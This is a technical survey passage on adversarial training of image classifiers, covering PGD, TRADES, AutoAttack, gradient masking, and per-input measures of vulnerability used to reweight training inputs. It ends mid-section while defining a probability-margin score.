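# How differently attacks affect individual inputs in robust networks, and whether the difference can guide training

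## What adversarial training does and how its results are tested

Adversarial training makes neural networks, chiefly image classifiers, harder to fool. An image classifier assigns a probability to each possible label and predicts the most probable one. Researchers have known for more than a decade that a small, deliberately chosen change to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, can make an otherwise accurate classifier predict the wrong label. The altered image is an *adversarial example*, the unaltered one is a *natural input*, and a procedure for finding the alteration is an *attack*. Adversarial training repeatedly attacks the network in its current state and trains it on the resulting adversarial examples. A network trained this way, called a *robust network*, resists many attacks that completely defeat an ordinary network, but it makes more mistakes on natural inputs.

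Adversarial training protects some inputs better than others, so an attack can affect two images quite differently even when a robust network classifies both with equal confidence. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to exploit this difference, mostly by instance reweighting, which gives some training inputs more weight than others. Judging whether that works requires knowing what adversarial training optimises and how researchers measure the results, because a good score under one attack has often been a poor predictor of the score under another.

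Most of the experiments use the same few datasets and networks. CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. SVHN contains small pictures of house-number digits from street photographs. ResNet-18 is an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections that skip some layers. WideResNet-34-10 (WRN-34-10) is a similar network with 34 layers, ten times as wide as the basic design and several times the size of ResNet-18.

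### The min-max objective and PGD

An attack needs a limit, since anyone can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog by changing enough of it. The usual limit is the *perturbation budget* ε, the largest change allowed to any one colour value of any pixel. On CIFAR-10 it is nearly always 8/255, or eight brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255, though the attack may spend that allowance on every pixel at once. The allowed versions of an input $x$ form the set

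$$S(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\},$$

where the norm is the largest change in any single value.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, $y$ is the correct label, and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which equals minus the logarithm of the true-class probability (the probability the network gives to the correct label). The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed version of $x$ with the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the average loss on those worst versions low. If the inner maximum were computed exactly, a low enough value for an input would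 guarantee that no allowed change could make the network misclassify it.

Exact maximisation is out of reach for networks of useful size, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For one input it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point inside $S(x)$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which gives the direction in which each value would raise the loss.
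3. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction, using only the sign of the gradient.
4. Project back: wherever a value has moved more than ε from the original, or has left the valid pixel range, return it to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y)\right).$$

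Training then treats the adversarial examples as ordinary data and updates the parameters on them. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, both on the 0–255 scale. Ten steps are now common, and in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with ten steps takes nine times as much computation as a regular one.

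The case for trusting PGD was empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. A network trained at this budget against a single large gradient step (the fast gradient sign method, FGSM) overfitted to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every input. On CIFAR-10, their wide residual network reached 87.3% *natural accuracy* (the share of test inputs classified correctly without an attack) and 45.8% *robust accuracy* (the share classified correctly under a named attack, here 20 steps of PGD). The same architecture reached 95.2% natural accuracy with ordinary training.

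### TRADES

The objective above trains only on adversarial examples and has no parameter to control how much natural accuracy to give up. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) added one in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the robust error, the share of inputs for which some allowed perturbation leads to a wrong label, into two parts. Natural error is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the *decision boundary*, the set of points where the predicted class changes.

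Their toy example shows that reducing natural error can increase vulnerability to attack. The inputs are points on a line, and the true label flips every ε. A classifier that follows the labels perfectly has zero natural error, but an attack that moves points by up to ε can push every one of them across a flip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, and attacks cannot raise its error above 50%.

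Their method, TRADES, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{x' \in S(x)} \mathrm{KL}\left(f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(x')\right) \right].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the natural input. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The divergence is $\sum_k p_k \log(p_k / p'_k)$, where $p_k$ and $p'_k$ are the probabilities of class $k$ on the natural and adversarial input. It is zero only when the two outputs give every class the same probability, so the KL term penalises any shift in the network's output under attack, even if the predicted class stays the same. The KL term doesn't use the label, so if the network misclassifies a natural input, this term favours the same mistake on the adversarial version, and only the first term favours the correct class. The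 attack inside TRADES also differs slightly from plain PGD because it takes steps that increase the KL divergence. That divergence has zero gradient at $x$, so the attack has to start from a copy of $x$ with a little random noise added.

The coefficient β (written 1/λ in the original) controls the trade-off between natural and robust accuracy. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured 91.31% natural and 26.53% robust accuracy at β = 0.1, 87.01% and 44.68% at β = 1, and 81.72% and 50.64% at β = 5. Gains in robustness shrank as β rose, while natural accuracy kept falling.

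### Attacks used for testing

Any practical attack gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower the measured value.

The simplest test is PGD with more steps than in training, commonly 20 (PGD-20) or 100 (PGD-100). Adding steps soon makes little difference. A WRN-34-10 that Zhang and colleagues trained with TRADES had 56.61% accuracy under PGD-20 and 56.43% under PGD with 1,000 steps. AutoAttack, a different attack described below, lowers the same network's accuracy to 53.08%.

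One way to vary the attack is to change the loss it maximises. The CW attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, uses a loss they proposed in 2016. This loss compares the true class's *logit*, the raw score that the network turns into a probability, with the highest logit among the wrong classes. In this literature, "CW" generally means PGD run on that loss, often for 30 steps. It tends to lower accuracy more than PGD on cross-entropy does. Bartoldson and colleagues note that accuracy after 40 PGD steps on the CW loss is only about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

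AutoAttack has been the standard since Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, assembled it from four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD on cross-entropy that needs no hand-tuned step size.
- APGD-DLR, the same procedure on a loss built from differences between logits.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
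- Square Attack, a *black-box* attack that uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, judging by the network's outputs alone.

An input counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. This matters because two attacks with the same success rate can succeed on different inputs. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give a small example with 50 test images in *RobustBench*, the software package behind a public leaderboard. Simple PGD leaves 58% of the images correctly classified. APGD-CE leaves 54%, or 27 images, and APGD-DLR then breaks one of those, which lowers the figure to 52%.

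The fixed settings close off another source of error, since authors who tune the attack on their own defence have little reason to tune it hard. When Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published defences, they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by over ten points, according to a survey by Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*. PGD remains in use beside the newer test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, from June 2026, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026)

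 reports PGD-20, PGD-100, 30-step CW and AutoAttack side by side, on ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10.

### Why a network can pass PGD and fail AutoAttack

A gap of a few points between PGD and AutoAttack is normal, because AutoAttack combines several attacks and can find failures that PGD misses. Larger gaps need another explanation, part of which is that a network can fit the attack it trained on. For this reason, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, warn that robustness to PGD may not carry over to other attacks. Training methods that save compute by using a one-step attack seem especially prone to this problem. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), for example, reports a network with 51.31% robust accuracy under PGD-50 and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

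The more serious cause is *gradient masking*, in which the network's gradients misdirect an attack and make the network look more robust than it is. PGD follows the local slope of the loss. If the loss surface around an input is jagged, the slope at one point is a poor guide to where the loss is high, and PGD stalls even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Square Attack is a black-box attack, so it does not depend on the slope. It is normally weaker than PGD, so when it beats PGD by a wide margin, gradient masking is the likely reason.

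Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, caught this happening in a method that many papers use as a baseline. They trained on CIFAR-100 twice with identical settings (β = 3, batches of 256 images, learning rate 0.1) and changed only the random seed:

| Run | Natural | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
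| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The second network looks better when judged by natural accuracy and PGD, but it is about half as robust as the first. The gap between PGD-10 and Square Attack was at least eight points in seven of ten runs at those settings, in all ten at β = 1, and in none at β = 6. Li and colleagues trace the problem to the KL term, because the network can reduce the measured divergence by making it hard for the training attack to find, without becoming any more stable. A gain under PGD alone is therefore weak evidence that a new training method improves robustness, and weaker still if the method changes the weight of the robust part of the loss.

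Results also depend on when during training the network is tested. In *robust overfitting*, robust accuracy on test inputs falls late in adversarial training while the training loss still improves. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) credits this finding to Rice and colleagues (2020) and adds that natural accuracy stays stable meanwhile, so the usual check for overfitting can miss it. Many papers therefore report results for both the best network saved during training and the last one. We learn little about either method by comparing one's best network with the other's last. The causes of robust overfitting are still disputed, including the role of fragile inputs.

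### How robust the best networks are now

Huang and colleagues say that training on large numbers of synthetic images, made by a generative model, is arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. Most of the top results on CIFAR-10 also use it. RobustBench lists 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack as the best reliable figure, with 93.68% natural accuracy, for a WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks that network first. An ordinarily trained network on RobustBench has 94.78% natural accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

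*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, as the top one. It is for the same network with an added component called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations inside the network. But an attack adapted to that component cuts the score to 73.10%, slightly below the score of the network without it. So AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, at least when a defence adds parts that interfere with gradients. On CIFAR-100, the best score is far lower, at 42.67% on RobustBench.

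Most experiments on instance reweighting use much smaller networks and no synthetic data, and in that setting accuracy under attack is near 50%. On the leaderboard, the best ResNet-18 trained without additional data has 52.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, the TRADES WRN-34-10 has 53.08%, and the original Mądry network has 44.04%. Accuracy in this setting has not risen much since. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a WRN-34-10 trained without synthetic images reached 55.27% with standard adversarial training and 57.71% with their addition, compared with 72.03% for a vision transformer (a different kind of network) trained with 50 million synthetic images.

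Scale probably won't close the rest of the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to networks of many sizes and predicted that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. They estimated that reaching human-level performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. They also showed people the images that AutoAttack had produced against their best network. In this small study, human accuracy was also near 90%, because about a tenth of the altered images no longer looked like their original label. If that estimate is right, a perturbation of 8/255 can change what some CIFAR-10 images show, and no training method should be expected to make those inputs robust.

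## How unevenly an attack affects individual inputs

A network with 50% robust accuracy fails on the other half of the test inputs for two different reasons. It gets some of them wrong before anyone attacks, and it gets the rest right until the attack changes its prediction. Together with the inputs that withstand the attack, that makes three groups:

- *kept* inputs, which the network classifies correctly with and without the attack
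- *lost* inputs, which it classifies correctly only without the attack
- *already wrong* inputs, which it misclassifies from the start

If a network misclassifies an input even without an attack, that input can't count as robust under attack, because the perturbation budget allows leaving the input unaltered.

For TRADES, Zhang and colleagues split robust error into natural error, which comes from inputs the network misclassifies even without an attack, and boundary error, which comes from inputs it classifies correctly until they are attacked.

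*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu et al., 2020) splits robust error on CIFAR-10 into natural error, the share of test images misclassified without an attack, and boundary error, the share classified correctly until attacked. For a close variant of ResNet-18 after standard adversarial training, natural error was 15.5% and boundary error under PGD was 40.9%, for a robust error of 56.4%. The attack overturned nearly half of the correct predictions. With TRADES, raising β from 1 to 6 cut boundary error from 43.1% to 29.9%, but some of that gain was offset by a rise in natural error from 14.6% to 19.6%. A stronger attack would increase boundary error and leave natural error unchanged.

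The groups also matter for the training loss, because the KL term in TRADES applies even to inputs the network already misclassifies. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) explains that MART, a later variant of adversarial training, treats correctly classified and misclassified inputs separately.

### Differences between classes

The best-known evidence that attacks affect inputs unevenly compares whole classes. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) summarises Xu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. Cats have about 89% natural accuracy and 17% robust accuracy, a gap of 72 points, while ships have 96% and 59%, a gap of 37. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so a shortage of data for one class can't explain the differences.

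Those gaps compare two different networks. The natural accuracies come from a network trained without attacks, and the robust accuracies come from an adversarially trained one. Part of each gap is therefore the natural accuracy that adversarial training costs, which has nothing to do with how an attack changes a given network's output. Xu and colleagues also give the natural accuracy of the robust network, so the comparison can use one network throughout:

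| Class | Kept | Lost | Already wrong | Share of correct images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 17.3% | 47.9% | 34.8% | 27% |
| Dog | 33.6% | 39.5% | 26.9% | 46% |
| Ship | 59.2% | 34.4% | 6.4% | 63% |
| Car | 65.7% | 28.2% | 6.1% | 70% |
| All ten classes | 43.6% | 40.9% | 15.5% | 52% |

The gap is now 48 points for cats and 34 for ships, so the classes differ by about 14 points instead of 35. Most of the original difference came from natural accuracy, which adversarial training lowered by 23.5 points for cats and 2.9 for ships. The remaining difference is still large. The robust network classified fewer cats than ships correctly without an attack, and only about a quarter of those cats were still classified correctly under attack, compared with nearly two thirds of the ships.

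A class outside the table had the highest boundary error, 55.9%, well above the figure for cats, so the attack overturned more correct predictions in that class than among cats. A method that targets the class with the lowest robust accuracy would therefore pick a different class here from one that targets the class with the most correct predictions lost to the attack.

Similar patterns appear in other networks. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) independently reported differences between classes on balanced data and found that they were larger after adversarial training. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) examined 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks with a score that gives a provable lower bound on the perturbation needed to change a prediction. They measured perturbations by Euclidean length instead of the largest change to any one value. Cat was the weakest class in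 13 of the 17 networks, and automobile was the strongest in 10. Networks with higher average scores tended to have a larger gap between their best and worst classes.

Some of that widening is unavoidable, because an attack at 8/255 makes an ordinarily trained network misclassify every image, so its classes can't differ under attack. The same caution applies to ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, found that adversarial training raised the standard deviation of class error under PGD from 4.71 to 15.77 points. Average error under attack was 94% before adversarial training and 70% after, so the classes had little room to differ at first. The results without an attack are easier to interpret, and their standard deviation rose only from 15.65 to 17.78 points.

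### Differences between single images

Class averages can't show how much images of the same class differ. A more direct measure is the *attack distance*, the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify a particular image. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, tested a CIFAR-10 network at budgets from 0 to 32/255 after training it with PGD at 8/255. They counted an image as robust only if it survived a large set of PGD attacks, including attacks made against other networks. Any image that breaks at a small budget also breaks at a larger one, so subtracting neighbouring accuracies gives the distribution of attack distances:

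| Attack distance | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Already wrong | 14.9% |
| Up to 4/255 | 17.4% |
| 4/255 to 8/255 | 21.3% |
| 8/255 to 12/255 | 19.8% |
| 12/255 to 16/255 | 14.3% |
| 16/255 to 20/255 | 7.6% |
| 20/255 to 24/255 | 3.1% |
| Over 24/255 | 1.6% |

Training used the same budget for every image, yet about a sixth of the test images are misclassified under perturbations half that size, and about an eighth are still classified correctly under perturbations twice as large. Many images first fail at perturbations just below or just above 8/255, so which ones count as robust depends heavily on the chosen budget.

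The input gradient, which PGD follows to raise the loss, also varies in size between images. If an attack moves every colour value by ε, the loss rises by roughly ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, computed that sum on natural ImageNet images for a robust vision transformer. The sum averaged 10.96 for images on which a ten-step PGD attack failed and 75.90 for images on which the attack succeeded.

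That sevenfold difference overstates the contrast between images that stay correctly classified under attack and images that the attack flips, because the "successes" include images that the network misclassified without any attack. Judging by the accuracy figures, these make up more than half of the successes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that these images mostly have large gradients and largely account for the two separate peaks in the distribution. It is unclear from the figures how far apart the other two groups would be without them.

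Adversarial training probably contributes to the unevenness. If an image's attack distance is greater than the training budget, lowering the loss at the edge of the budget raises a lower bound on that distance. If the distance is smaller, the perturbed training example is already on the wrong side of the boundary. The update can then lower the loss there without moving the boundary away from the natural image, and may even move the boundary closer.

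Ding and colleagues tested this by tracking the Euclidean distances of 500 training images. After PGD training with a budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had distances below 0.05, while others were above 2.5. With their own method, MMA, which sets a separate budget for each image, 20.4% were below 0.05. Both shares include images that were already misclassified, since those have a distance of zero. Still, changing the training method nearly halved the share, which suggests that the image alone doesn't determine fragility.

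### Closeness to the decision boundary

Researchers usually offer four explanations for why some inputs are more fragile: the inputs lie close to a decision boundary, belong to a class that resembles another, depend on features that an attack can reverse, or have ambiguous or wrong labels. Individual images in many robust networks provide direct evidence for the decision boundary explanation. There is some evidence of the same kind for the explanation about reversible features, but from far fewer networks. The evidence for the other two is mostly about classes.

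Explaining an image's vulnerability by its closeness to the boundary is circular if closeness only means a short attack distance. The useful claim is that the network's output on the natural image already shows which images are close. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* using the *logit margin*, the difference between a network's two highest logits. They estimated the attack distance of all 10,000 test images for 32 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then compared the ranking by distance with the ranking by logit margin.

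The rankings agreed well in 30 of the 32 networks, with Kendall correlations between 0.68 and 0.85. A ResNet-18 trained in the standard way had a correlation of 0.75, which means that in about seven of every eight pairs of images, the image with the larger margin also has the larger attack distance. In most robust networks, then, the natural output already predicts much of the outcome of an attack. This limits the observation that began this literature, that equally confident predictions can fare differently under attack.

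The logit margin only partly predicts an image's attack distance. A threshold on that ResNet-18's margin that catches 95% of the images within 8/255 of the boundary would also flag 23% of those farther away. Two images with the same margin can have different attack distances because the margin may shrink faster around one of them.

The correlation was much weaker in the other two networks, at 0.28 and 0.43. Both were trained with methods designed to enlarge the attack distances of individual images, one of them MMA. Ngnawé and colleagues don't attribute the weak correlations to these methods, and two networks are too few to settle the matter. But the results are a reason for caution about training on any per-input score, because the score may stop tracking the attack distance once it is used in training. The MMA network's robust accuracy was 47.18% in its developers' PGD tests but only 41.44%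 under AutoAttack.

Ordinary networks seem to behave differently. In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) looked for images that were easy to attack across several architectures, none of them adversarially trained. A small detector that used the networks' internal representations identified these images better than confidence did, even for an architecture it wasn't trained on. They concluded that uncertainty is a poor proxy for distance to the decision boundary. That conclusion shouldn't be applied to robust networks, where the evidence from Ngnawé and colleagues supports the opposite.

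### Similar classes

Fakorede and colleagues argue that an image is vulnerable when its features also correlate with a similar class, and they note that robust networks often misclassify cats and dogs. The class figures fit this account, since cats and dogs look alike and both do badly under attack. But CIFAR-10 also contains trucks, which look more like cars than ships or frogs do, and yet cars are among the most robust images. Similarity between classes therefore can't be the whole explanation, and none of these studies measured whether cats that look more like dogs are more vulnerable to attack.

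Xu and colleagues instead attribute the unevenness to how varied each class is. In their model, two classes form clouds of points around opposite centres, and one cloud is more spread out. Even without an attack, the best straight boundary misclassifies more points from the spread-out class. An attack can move every point towards the opposite centre by up to ε, so training against it amounts to solving the ordinary problem with the centres closer together. This shifts the best boundary towards the spread-out class, so adversarial training raises natural error in that class and lowers it in the other.

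This shows that accuracy can diverge between classes without a large fall in the average. The model is only partly right about CIFAR-10. It correctly predicts that cats lose far more accuracy than cars, but it also predicts that the natural error of cars falls, when in fact it rose from 1.8% to 6.1%.

### Features that an attack can reverse

Another account starts from what the network has learned to rely on. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to *non-robust features*, patterns in the data that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can destroy or reverse. *Robust features* remain predictive under attack. Formally, a feature $\phi$ gives an input a score for each class. It is useful if the score of the correct class, $\phi_y(x)$, is high on average, and robustly useful if that average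 stays high after the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ of each input:

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_y(x)] \ge \rho \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \phi_y(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

The main evidence that such features exist comes from training on images whose labels look wrong. Researchers perturb each training image until an ordinary network assigns it to another class, label it with that class, and train a new network on the result. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). With randomly chosen target classes, the new network reached 62.0% accuracy on normal test images, even though almost every training label would look wrong to a person. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target classes.

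It is less clear what these patterns look like. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people also recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. That would connect the feature account to similar classes, since small details may separate them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way natural ones are. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

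The account explains unevenness only if images differ in how much their correct classification depends on non-robust features. Fakorede and colleagues assume this when they justify their weights, but they don't measure the features. Crawford and colleagues come closer to measuring them. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation also changed the average output of four other networks, identical except for their random seeds. They divided that change by the typical difference between natural images of the two classes involved. The resulting score is near 1 if the perturbation changed features that all the networks use, and near 0 if it exploited a flaw specific to the attacked network.

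For a robust ResNet-50 attacked at the usual budget of 8/255, 36.6% of the successful adversarial examples scored below 0.10, compared with only 3.5% at 32/255. These low-scoring attacks barely affect the features that the networks share, so the feature account can't explain them. An image misclassified because of such an attack might well withstand an attack on a network trained with another seed, in which case its fragility would depend more on the training run than on the image.

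Other results suggest that robust networks share some weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares the input regions where different classifiers are sensitive to attack. The similarity is near zero between ordinary networks but consistently positive between robust ones, even across architectures. Adversarial examples also transfer better between robust networks. However, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) finds that networks' predictions on ordinary images become less alike as the networks become more robust. Two robust networks may therefore be sensitive in the same parts of an image but differ in which images they misclassify without an attack.

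### Ambiguous or wrong labels

If an image has the wrong label, a network that recognises its content will count as mistaken, and training will push the network towards the wrong label. An image that could reasonably belong to two classes may rightly lie near the boundary between them. Both ideas are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for them.

The closest test uses ImageNet-ReaL, a set of reassessed labels for ImageNet's validation images that allows more than one correct answer per image. Amerehi and Healy scored their networks on both the original labels and the new ones. The new labels reduced the spread of natural error between classes from 15.65 to 12.78 points for the ordinary network and from 17.78 to 15.24 for the adversarially trained one. Label problems therefore account for some of the spread, but they don't explain why adversarial training widened it, because the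 increase was similar under the original labels (2.1 points) and the new ones (2.5 points).

This comparison covers only class averages of natural error. Amerehi and Healy did not use the new labels to score images under attack or check whether the images with corrected labels were the fragile ones. Better labels also wouldn't help when the perturbation changes what an image shows, as it sometimes did in the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues.

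## Measures of how vulnerable a single input is

Training differently on fragile inputs requires a score for how fragile each one is. Researchers have built such scores from the network's output on the natural input, from its output on the adversarial example, from the progress of the attack, and from the loss over a whole training run. The scores often disagree, as three made-up inputs show. There are three classes, and the true class comes first:

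| Input | Natural output | Output under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) |
| B | (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | (0.20, 0.75, 0.05) |
| C | (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) | (0.25, 0.68, 0.07) |

The network keeps A under attack, loses B, and already has C wrong. A and B look identical until someone attacks them.

### Distance to the decision boundary

In symbols, the attack distance that most of the scores try to approximate is

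$$r(x) = \min\{\|\delta\|_\infty : F(x+\delta) \neq y\}$$

where $F(x)$ is the predicted class and $y$ the correct label. Ngnawé and colleagues use a slightly different quantity, the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct. The two agree for A and B. For C, the attack distance is zero but theirs is not, and an image that the network gets confidently wrong can have a very large one. A large distance in their sense means a stable prediction, which may be a stable mistake.

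Nobody can compute either distance exactly for a network of useful size. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) compares the distances that attacks find with exact ones from a solver, which limited it to networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, while ResNet-18 has about 11 million. For larger networks, researchers use the size of the shortest successful perturbation that an attack finds, which can overestimate the true distance but never underestimate it. The same paper points out that a consistent overestimate would do little harm. If every distance came out 10% too long, a simple correction would fix the values, and the ranking of inputs would be unaffected. An attack that works well on some images and badly on others is a more serious problem because it can make the ranking wrong.

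Ngnawé and colleagues estimated distances with FAB, AutoAttack's smallest-perturbation attack, and ran it without a budget. As a check, they counted the correctly classified images with distances above 8/255 and compared that share with accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by an average of 1.3 points for CIFAR-10 networks and 0.48 for CIFAR-100 networks. These small differences support the totals at one budget, but they are weaker evidence that the distances rank individual images correctly.

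A much cheaper estimate needs only one linear approximation. Suppose the true class leads the strongest wrong class $j$ by a logit gap of $z_y - z_j$. The gap shrinks under attack much as the loss rises, by roughly the perturbation size times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so it reaches zero at

$$r(x) \approx \frac{z_y(x) - z_j(x)}{\|\nabla_x z_y(x) - \nabla_x z_j(x)\|_1}.$$

With colour values on a scale of 0 to 1, a logit gap of 2 and a gradient sum of 50 give an estimated distance of 0.04, or about 10/255. With a gradient sum of 100, the same gap gives about 5/255. Brooks and colleagues describe how Elsayed and colleagues built a training loss on this estimate. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same up to the boundary. FAB recomputes the approximation at each new point, which takes far more computation, especially when there are many classes to check.

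Even the exact distance from an image to the decision boundary describes only the nearest failure. Two images can be equally far from the boundary even if one fails only in a narrow range of directions and the other fails in most directions. Measuring that difference would require an average over each image's neighbourhood, and Ngnawé and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

### Steps until the attack succeeds

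*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) replaces the distance with a count that takes almost no extra computation, because training already runs the attack. Before each of the attack's $K$ steps, usually ten, the algorithm checks whether the network still classifies the current version of the image correctly. If so, it adds one to a counter, κ. An input that the network already misclassifies before the attack has κ = 0, and one that passes every check has κ = $K$. An input near the boundary should need few steps to cross it, so the paper uses κ times the step size as a proxy for distance.

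Multiplying κ by the step size gives the distance to the boundary for the first few steps at most. With steps of 2/255, a perturbation can reach the limit of 8/255 after four steps. Later steps can only change the perturbation within that limit, so an input with κ = 8 is not 16/255 from the boundary.

The count also depends on the attack's path. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a single image. PGD failed to break the image within the limit of 50 steps, and the loss stopped rising after about 14, so the image got the highest possible κ. A version of PGD with momentum and an adjustable step size broke the same image at the 15th step.

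Another weakness is that ten steps allow only 11 different values for the whole dataset. The top value is the least informative because it groups images far from the boundary with images that would be misclassified under a better attack and images that are misclassified only at the last step, after the final check. Wang and colleagues found vulnerable CIFAR-10 images in this group.

A would have κ = 10 and C would have κ = 0. For B, κ depends on when the attack first crossed the boundary, which the final output does not show.

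### Scores from the natural output

The scores that take the least compute need only one pass through the network and no attack. Fakorede and colleagues call one input more vulnerable than another if the network gives its correct label a lower probability, $p_y(x)$. By this score, C is the most vulnerable of the three inputs, with a probability of 0.40.

The true-class probability leaves out how the network divides the rest. C is wrong because one rival has 0.50. In a ten-class problem, an input could also have 0.40 for the true class and about 0.07 for each of the other nine, and the network would classify it correctly by a wide margin. The probability margin (PM) of Wang and colleagues takes the strongest rival into account:

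$$\text{PM-nat} = p_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} p_j(x)$$

It is positive for a correct prediction, zero on the decision boundary and negative for a wrong prediction. A and B have a PM-nat of 0.83, and C has −0.10.

A related score uses all the wrong classes. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, measure how far the class probabilities lie from that of the true class:

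$$d_{\text{std}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\left(p_k(x) - p_y(x)\right)^2}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. They treat a low value as a sign of vulnerability. But squaring removes the sign, so a true class far below a rival can look much like one far above it. The output (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), a confident mistake, scores 0.49. A correct output of (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) scores only 0.34, and input C scores 0.18. The confident mistake would count as the safest of these. The effect is weaker with ten classes, because the other eight wrong classes then contribute most of the sum for a correct prediction.

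No score of this kind can separate A from B, since their natural outputs are the same.

### Scores from the output under attack

PM-adv is the same margin computed on the adversarial example $x'$:

$$\text{PM-adv} = p_y(x') - \max_{j \neq y} p_j(x')$$

Adversarial training already produces $x'$ and the network's output on it, so computing PM-adv takes almost no extra computation. The score is 0.15 for A, which survived the attack, and negative for B (−0.55) and C (−0.43), which didn't. It doesn't distinguish B, which the network classified correctly before the attack, from C, which was already misclassified. PM-adv also depends on the quality of the attack, because the margin stays too high if the attack stalls.

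Wang and colleagues also define PM-dif, the drop in true-class probability up to the step $t$ at which the attack first succeeds:

$$\text{PM-dif} = p_y(x) - p_y(x^{t})$$

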